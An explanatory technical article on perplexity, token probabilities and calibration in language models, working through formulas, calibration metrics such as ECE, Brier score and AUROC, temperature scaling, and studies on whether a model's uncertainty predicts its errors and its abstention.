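# Perplexity, calibration and abstention in language and vision models

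## What perplexity is, and what it would mean for it to predict a withheld answer

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The lower the perplexity, the higher the probability the model gave to the words that came next. Speech-recognition researchers introduced the measure in 1977 to express how difficult a recognition task was, and developers still use it to compare language models. It has since also become a gauge of how uncertain a model is about its own answers.

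The second use suggests that perplexity should predict when a model will decline to answer, if a question's difficulty affects the model's probabilities and the model's behaviour depends on those probabilities. Experiments can test this, but the result also depends on which text one scores and what one counts as declining.

### From text to token probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers, which a neural network processes. The network then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities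 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Each of these is a token probability, which is the probability the model gives to a particular next token, given everything before it. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

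The chosen token may be the most probable one or a random draw. Temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. The network is the same in each case, so a reported token probability means little without the temperature used to compute it.

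Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text produces a base model, which only continues text. When an early GPT model was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. The model learns to predict only the response, with the instruction as context. Next, preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model towards the one that people (or another model) preferred. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

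"I don't know" is a string of tokens, and this later training can make it more or less probable. In one preference pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the question is what malaria is, the chosen response is a definition, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for a model that has read about malaria, but it shows that training can directly change the probability of those words, whatever the model knows about the next question.

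### The formula and a worked example

For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

Suppose a model reading the sentence "The small dog barked" assigns these invented probabilities to its words: 0.10 to "The", 0.02 to "small" after "The", 0.25 to "dog" after "The small", and 0.20 to "barked" after "The small dog". Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −3.91, −1.39 and −1.61, which sum to −9.21 and average −2.30. The perplexity is therefore exp(2.30), or 10. Multiplying the four probabilities to get 0.0001 and taking the fourth root of the inverse gives the same result.

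A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every position. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty, and perplexity has no upper limit. Researchers often call it "surprise", which is only shorthand for low probability.

One unlikely token can move the figure a good deal in a short text. Misspell "small" as "smal", let its probability fall to 0.0002 and leave the others alone, and the perplexity rises from 10 to about 32. (Leaving the others alone is generous: a typing error may split into several tokens, and it can disturb the predictions that follow.)

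Perplexity averages over tokens because the probability of a text shrinks with every token added, so without averaging a long text would always look worse than a short one. But two models that split the same text into different numbers of tokens divide by different values of *n*, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing perplexities only between models that use the same tokenizer.

Entropy is closely related to perplexity, but it measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens that might have occurred, while perplexity depends on the probability of the tokens that did (*LPDS*, 2026). After "So long and thanks for", the entropy is the same whichever of the four words comes next, and corresponds to about 3.4 equally likely options. The perplexity of the next word alone is 2.3 if that word is "all" and about 12 if it is "that".

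### Question, answer and decisive token

The formula leaves open which text to score, and much of the confusion about perplexity and uncertainty comes from that.

Applying the formula to the user's question gives the input perplexity, which measures how predictable the question's wording was. Applying it to the model's response, with the question as context, gives the answer perplexity. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses answer perplexity, as does *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which treats responses with higher values as more suspect. According to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), the usual practice is to score the starting context and the response as one sequence. That paper scores only the generated part,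 because differences between contexts would otherwise distort the comparison between answers.

Answer perplexity also differs from the perplexity that developers report when they compare models, which they measure on text somebody else wrote. Answer perplexity is measured on tokens the model has just selected using its own probabilities, so a model that always picks its most probable token will tend to have low perplexity on its own output, whether or not the answer is right.

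The remaining quantity is the model's confidence in the one token or option that carries the answer. When a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, most of the information is in whether the next token is "Charles". In a multiple-choice test, it is in the letter of the chosen option. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and use the probability of "A" as the confidence.

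Averaging over tokens can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a response has ten tokens, of which nine are routine phrasing at a probability of 0.98 each and one is the fact in question, at 0.10. The answer perplexity is 1.28, close to the minimum of 1. If the model had given only the fact, the perplexity would have been 10, even though the model's information about the fact is the same in both cases.

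Two questions show how far apart these quantities can lie. The first is "wat iz teh captial of frnace". Its fragments are improbable one after another, yet the answer is trivial and a competent model will give "Paris" a probability near 1. The second is "In what year was the schoolteacher Edvin Halloran born?", where the name is invented and stands for anyone whom the training text barely mentions. The question is fluent, and apart from the name most of its tokens are easy to predict. A model without the fact can still tell that a year should follow, and may spread its probability thinly over several decades. Plausible figures for the two, again invented, would look like this:

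| | Misspelled question, trivial answer | Fluent question, obscure person |
|---|---|---|
| Input perplexity | 500 | 12 |
| Answer perplexity, answer in a ten-token sentence | 1.02 | 1.51 |
| Answer perplexity, answer as a single token | 1.03 | 50 |
| Confidence in the decisive token | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Input perplexity puts the two questions in the wrong order, and answer perplexity puts them in the right order, though the gap is slight when the answer is a full sentence. Confidence in the decisive token separates them clearly, but only because we assumed that the model spreads probability across several years. If the training text contained a better-known Halloran with a different birth year, the model might give that year a probability of 0.9, and every figure in the right-hand column would look reassuring even though the answer was wrong.

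Input perplexity may still be informative. Hard questions may use rarer words on average, and a weak tendency can hold over thousands of questions despite many counterexamples. But a finding about one of these quantities does not, by itself, establish anything about the others.

### Abstention, refusal and selective prediction

"The model did not answer" is as ambiguous as "perplexity". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer a query. It lists three grounds for withholding a response: the question may not be answerable, the model may not be confident enough, or an answer may conflict with human values. This scheme is reasonable for designing a chatbot but too broad for a claim about uncertainty, because the third ground has nothing to do with the model's knowledge.

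Here, *abstention* means only that the model itself withholds an answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence, as when it responds to the question about Halloran by stating that it has no reliable information. *Refusal* means that the model withholds an answer because a rule or policy forbids it. Instruction-tuning data also contain refusals, such as a response that declines, on legal and ethical grounds, a request for ways to obtain someone's social security number. Because a model can refuse while giving very high probability to a correct answer, counting refusals as abstentions would make the relation between abstention and perplexity look weaker than it is, or even random.

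*Selective prediction* happens outside the model. The model answers every question, and a separate program computes a score such as answer perplexity or P(True) and withholds the answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. The user may see the same notice as when a model abstains, but here the engineer who set the threshold made the decision, not the model. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates selective prediction from the model's own abstention in its design for models that handle images as well as text. One part applies a threshold to an uncertainty score. An optional extra pass queries the model about whether it would abstain and flags the response if so, whatever the score.

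Real outputs do not always fit the definitions neatly. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of abstaining expression, but only one, declining for lack of knowledge or certainty, is plainly abstention in the narrow sense. A bare statement that the model cannot assist could be either abstention or a refusal, and some researchers count such statements with keyword searches, which cannot separate the two. Some responses decline and then guess anyway, and the measured rate of abstention can depend on how researchers count them.

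### A chain of three links

With these terms fixed, the claim that perplexity predicts a withheld answer comes apart into three:

1. Difficulty shows in the token probabilities.
2. Those probabilities track error.
3. The model acts on them by abstaining.

All three must also hold under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers used to train or adjust the model and the inputs it receives in use.

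Even if difficulty correlates with low confidence, and low confidence with abstention, difficulty may not correlate with abstention. If the first two correlations were both 0.6, a respectable result for each, the third could still lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1, because the hard questions that lower the model's confidence need not be the ones on which it abstains. If both were 0.8, the third would be at least 0.28.

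Testing whether the probabilities reflect difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that isn't derived from them, such as the share of attempts that fail. The claim is false for a given quantity if hard and easy questions receive the same range of values, or if the values follow something else, such as spelling. The misspelled question is one example of values following spelling, but showing that the claim is false would require the same pattern across a large and varied set of questions.

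Perplexity can't predict errors if wrong answers come with the same confidence as right ones. The literature separately measures whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones and whether answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this risk to perplexity itself, which mixes how confident a prediction is with whether it is correct.

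The claim that perplexity predicts abstention concerns the probabilities of the answer the model would have given if it had not abstained. In a trivial sense, token probabilities always determine whether a model abstains, since it generates "I don't know" from them like any other text. The perplexity of that sentence does not help test the claim, because the sentence is stock phrasing and its perplexity is probably low. An experimenter has to obtain an answer first, with no option to decline, and then ask the question again with that option. If the model abstains equally often whether its confidence in the first answer was high or low, perplexity does not predict abstention.

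A correlation between perplexity and abstention would still not show why the model abstains. A model might have learned from its training examples that questions about obscure people usually get "I don't know", and abstain because of the topic, regardless of its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) addresses this by modeling the probability of abstaining as a function of both confidence and question difficulty, and by checking whether features of the question's wording explain the choice as well. A stronger test is to change the confidence and see whether abstention changes with it. If it does not, perplexity may still predict abstention, but the model's confidence is not causing it. Successful selective prediction would not show that confidence causes abstention either, because it requires only that confidence track error and would work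 just as well on a model that never abstained.

Distribution shift can break any of the three without affecting the others. A model might spread its probability over many years for an unknown birth date in English but concentrate it on one wrong year in a language it has seen less of, which breaks the link to error. Or the abstention it learned from a narrow set of examples might not carry over to a new kind of question, even though its probabilities remain informative. In either case, a threshold or correlation that held on familiar questions fails on new ones, and testing only on familiar questions would not reveal this.

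## How well models' probabilities match their accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and discrimination is how well that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A confidence threshold can separate correct answers from errors only if discrimination is good. Many published results are about calibration, so a good score does not always mean that a model's confidence could guide abstention.

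### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence is continuous and few answers share precisely the same value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right.

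A reliability diagram groups a model's answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

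$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. Wang (2023) points out in *Calibration in Deep Learning* that the choice of bins affects the result. An overconfident group can also cancel an underconfident one in the same bin. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put equal numbers of answers in each, so a difference of one percentage point between two papers means little.

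The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. If we group the answers by their exact confidence value, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1 - a_k)$$

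where $a_k$ is the accuracy of the $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$. The left-hand sum penalises miscalibration. The right-hand sum is small when each confidence value collects almost only right answers or almost only wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

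$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one model reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. Suppose a second model is right half the time, and reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. It is overconfident by about 44 percentage points on average, but a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 would separate all its right answers from its wrong ones.

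| | Always 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0.99 when right, 0.90 when wrong, right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.455 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

A model that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either lets all its answers through or withholds them all. Suppose a second model reports 0.99 on half its answers, all of them right, and 0.90 on the other half, all of them wrong. It is badly overconfident, because the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.01 and 0.90, which average 0.455. Yet a threshold of 0.95 withholds every wrong answer and no right one. The first model also has the better Brier score, even though its confidence is useless for abstention. Relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.90 as 0 would fix the second model's overconfidence, but no relabelling would help the first model separate right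 answers from wrong ones.

Calibration matters when choosing the confidence threshold below which a model abstains. If the model is calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 leaves answers that are right at least 80% of the time on average. For an overconfident model, the threshold might have to be 0.95 to reach the same accuracy, and an engineer would need labelled examples to find it.

### Temperature scaling

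The most popular repair for overconfidence uses temperature, the same setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. An engineer takes a set of questions with known answers, finds the one temperature $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall, and applies it to every later question. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ options, the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

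Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. If the model is right on 65% of such questions, it is now calibrated. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order, so the model's choice and its accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. It also describes a case where the method fails. If the model makes no errors on the labelled set, perhaps because the set is too small, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model more confident instead of less.

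Passing a single confidence score through a strictly increasing function preserves the order of answers across questions, so AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling does this for questions with two options. With three or more, the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. A question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 initially ranks just above one with 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, but at a temperature of 2 their top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.45. Such swaps can raise or lower AUROC slightly, but temperature scaling adds no information about which answers are right.

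The studies below also use two other corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can shift confidence as well as stretch it. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can give several answers the same confidence but doesn't reverse their order.

### From image classifiers to GPT-4

Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017 with networks that classify images and documents. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for an older, less accurate five-layer design. Temperature scaling cut the larger network's ECE to 1.26%. They attributed the overconfidence to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming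 more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network became more overconfident.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them only pretrained. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed lettered options and the model had to answer with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

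Kadavath and colleagues also tested P(True), the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being true. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them improved results on short-answer tasks.

Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", can be computed without a proposed answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be right. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and separated questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. Calibration was often poor on other kinds of task.

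In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. These models seemed very miscalibrated, but using a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. According to *March 2023* (2023), a set of reading notes on OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but post-training (the stages that follow pretraining) significantly hurt its calibration.

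Calibration differed widely from one generation of models to the next. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the answers to which it gave a similar probability.

### Calibration over meanings

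These early results mostly concern single tokens, such as the letter of an option. An open question is harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and the probability of any one of them understates the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all the responses that mean the same thing. The confidence is the total for the most probable meaning:

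$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_k \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible response, and $B$ a function that assigns each response to a meaning. Nobody can list every possible response, so they sampled 50 per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning (with the help of another language model where needed), and counted the share in the largest group.

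In one study, more than 650 evaluations tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much larger ones. Calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, so a model that was wrong most of the time could still be well calibrated if its confidence was equally low.

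This is surprising, since pretraining scores a model on its next token and never on the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by way of the training loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering its leading answer to 60% and scaling up the others would reduce the average loss by

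$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

per question. If the model can easily learn such an adjustment, training should already have found it. They prove that perfect calibration over meanings is equivalent to there being no improvement of this kind left to make. That pretraining actually finds the easy improvements is an assumption, which they support with partial proofs and experiments.

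The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, which answer it is likely to give. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers could be predicted well this way were also better calibrated.

A model can satisfy the theory perfectly even if its probabilities do not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, it could give 60% to its leading answer on every question and be right 60% of the time.

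### What post-training changes

The same argument suggests that instruction tuning on example responses should largely preserve calibration, because it uses the same loss as pretraining, and that methods that reward preferred responses should harm it. Those methods use other objectives, which do not penalise a model for being 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version tuned on example responses, and that tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference alignment. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models in their wider set were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

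Tuning on example responses can worsen calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, varying the share whose answers the model already knew. With known material, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, and average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong predictions. With unfamiliar material, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for known material.

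This doesn't necessarily contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, whose argument concerns a model's loss on questions it has not trained on. Further training on familiar answers can reduce the training loss without reducing the loss on new questions, much as Guo and colleagues saw with images. Removing a quarter of the known questions from the training data improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead penalized confidence on the questions the model already knew, which reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 57% on average relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

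Much of the damage that post-training does to calibration can be reversed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that temperature scaling with labelled answers reduced a post-trained model's ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%. The paper's own method needs no labels and instead corrects the post-trained model using its pre-trained version as a reference.

Poor discrimination between correct and incorrect answers is harder to fix than poor calibration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Recalibration can replace that 1.0 with the group's true accuracy, and after recalibration GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was no higher than 4.8% on any of the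 benchmarks. But no threshold on the raw score can separate correct from incorrect answers within that group, because they all have the same score.

### What long reasoning changes

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this to break calibration over meanings, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. On the mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

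Unexpectedly, the base models were underconfident on grade-school problems. The most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 30 of the 50 give the same answer, the measured confidence is 0.6 even though the answer is nearly certain to be correct. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on a harder set drawn mainly from competition mathematics.

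Token probabilities taken from a single response give a different picture. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on two mathematics and three question-answering datasets. Not every model followed the required format on every task, which left 36 combinations of model and dataset. One of their scores is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, reasoning included, which is in effect the inverse of its perplexity. Another uses only the tokens of the final answer. The averages were as follows:

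| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, whole response, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement across 100 sampled responses | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Token probabilities were consistently overconfident, and more so where the models were less accurate. The whole-response score had an ECE of 0.102 on mathematics and 0.293 on question answering. Calibration was worse when the score covered only the final answer, although this should remove the noise of routine phrasing. A likely reason is that the model's reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability of the last few tokens reflects how well the answer follows from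 the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong.

Recalibration can reduce calibration error without making confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zollo and colleagues recalibrated scores with isotonic regression, using agreement between two sampled responses to the same question instead of correctness labels. ECE fell by about two-thirds, but AUROC stayed at about 0.65, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer outranked a randomly chosen wrong one only about 65% of the time. A threshold on the recalibrated score would therefore let through many errors or withhold many right answers. The researchers also found that confidence taken from a paired base model was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested.

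Agreement across 100 responses separated right from wrong answers much better than the token probabilities of a single response did, but it required generating 100 responses for every question. It also doesn't reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Verbal confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which doesn't require access to its token probabilities. Pretraining doesn't tie these statements to accuracy the way the training loss ties token probabilities to accuracy, so there is less reason to expect them to be calibrated.

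In tests by Zollo and colleagues, verbal confidence was worse than the whole-response token probability on all three measures, even with the best of ten prompts for eliciting it, though it was slightly better than the probability of the answer tokens. In one comparison on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.323 and an AUROC of 0.712 for token probability, and 0.369 and 0.616 for verbal confidence, a larger loss in discrimination than in calibration.

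The difficulty of the questions also matters. *REHEARSE* (2025), which proposes a method for improving verbal confidence, reports an ECE of 0.199 and an AUROC of 0.650 for Llama-3.1-8B's uncorrected confidence statements on TriviaQA. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, one of the models in the study answered 33% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.570. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 90%. Its AUROC was 0.507, so its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as chance.

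Newer models can be just as badly calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested models on labeling texts for qualities such as politeness and emotion. On one task, GPT-5-mini's verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.624 and GPT-5-nano's had an ECE of 0.446. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's ECE only to 0.351, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.005.

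Platt scaling may have worked better than temperature scaling for GPT-5-mini because temperature scaling can move a single confidence value towards 0.5 but never past it, while Platt scaling can go below 0.5. After temperature scaling, the model's Brier score was 0.251, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would score if each label counts as right or wrong. If the model was also overconfident, its ECE of 0.351 implies that it was right only about 15% of the time. A constant confidence of 0.15 would have had a Brier score of about 0.13, and the score after Platt scaling was 0.130. The corrected confidence was therefore probably close to constant, which would make it well calibrated but almost useless for deciding which labels to withhold.

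## What perplexity reveals about difficulty and error, and what it misses

Most of the confidence scores in the calibration studies came from single tokens or from many sampled responses. Perplexity takes less compute than sampling because it needs only one pass over one text, but it averages over every token, including those that don't matter to the answer. The perplexity of a question only weakly predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. The perplexity of the answer is a better predictor on some tasks but doesn't work at all on others.

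### The perplexity of the question

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how well a model performs a task. On AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, the open model OPT-175B was right 40.9% of the time with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) suggested that models do better with wording that resembles their training text, and used perplexity to estimate the resemblance. For each task they wrote a few prompts by hand, then used GPT-3 and machine translation to paraphrase them into a hundred or more versions.

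Across the AG News prompts, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77 for OPT-175B, so more predictable prompts tended to give higher accuracy. The correlation was weaker on the other tasks. It was −0.51 for sorting encyclopedia entries by topic and −0.04 for judging grammar, and it was slightly positive for film reviews (0.14) and offensive tweets (0.18).

Prompt length did not explain the correlation between perplexity and performance, because length hardly correlated with performance. Punctuation explained some of it. On a word-translation task, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results, and among those prompts alone the correlation weakened from about −0.45 to between −0.28 and −0.38.

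All these correlations compare different wordings of the same task, each averaged over 1,000 examples. They can help an engineer choose a prompt, but they don't show that the model will fail on the articles with the highest perplexity.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested individual questions. Three instruction-tuned models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), always choosing the most probable token. The researchers then measured how well the perplexity of the question separated those the model got right from those it got wrong. The AUROC values were as follows:

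| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.8B | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.536 |
| Llama-8B | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.532 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.540 |

Even in the best case, a question the model could answer had lower input perplexity than one it couldn't answer just 62% of the time. On the mathematics problems, input perplexity was little better than chance at distinguishing the two.

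Averages can make the relation look stronger than this. *R-Tuning* (2023), which proposes a way to train models to admit ignorance, reports lower average perplexity on the questions a model answers correctly than on the rest. That is compatible with the results above. If perplexity had a bell-shaped distribution of equal width in each group, an AUROC of 0.58 would put the averages only about 0.3 standard deviations apart, and the distributions would mostly overlap.

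Some signals available before a model answers are more informative than input perplexity. Chen and colleagues asked each model whether it could answer the question, and combined the probability of "Yes" across the network's layers and the last tokens of the prompt. With Qwen-14B, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.671 over the three datasets, compared with 0.577 for input perplexity. With the smallest model, Phi-3.8B, the gain was only about 0.02.

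The relation almost disappears on harder mathematics. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions over each problem's wording, which is closely related to input perplexity, and compared it with the share of 64 attempts that were correct. The problems came from a standard test set and two years of AIME, an American school competition. The average rank correlation was 0.07, whereas the familiarity hypothesis predicts a negative correlation.

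Logic problems help explain why, because their difficulty can change while their vocabulary stays the same. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, built 24,000 yes-or-no questions from 24 logical forms. In one form, the premises are that if Jane isn't watching a show then John is reading a book, and that Jane isn't watching a show. The question is whether John is reading. In another, the first premise is the same, but the second is that John isn't reading, and the question is whether Jane is watching. Both inferences are valid and the wording is nearly the same, but Llama-3-70B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.77 on the first form and 0.52 on the second.

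Across ten open models and the valid logical forms, the correlation between a question's perplexity and the probability of the right answer was −0.09. This is statistically significant with so many questions, but far too weak to predict individual errors. Wang and Shi then replaced the ordinary words with invented ones, as in "sweeping prandates". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, yet for many of the logical forms performance did not fall as the correlation would suggest. They point out that text can be improbable because it is out of context, ungrammatical, semantically odd or just rare. A single perplexity figure combines these causes, and none of them is the same as the inference being hard.

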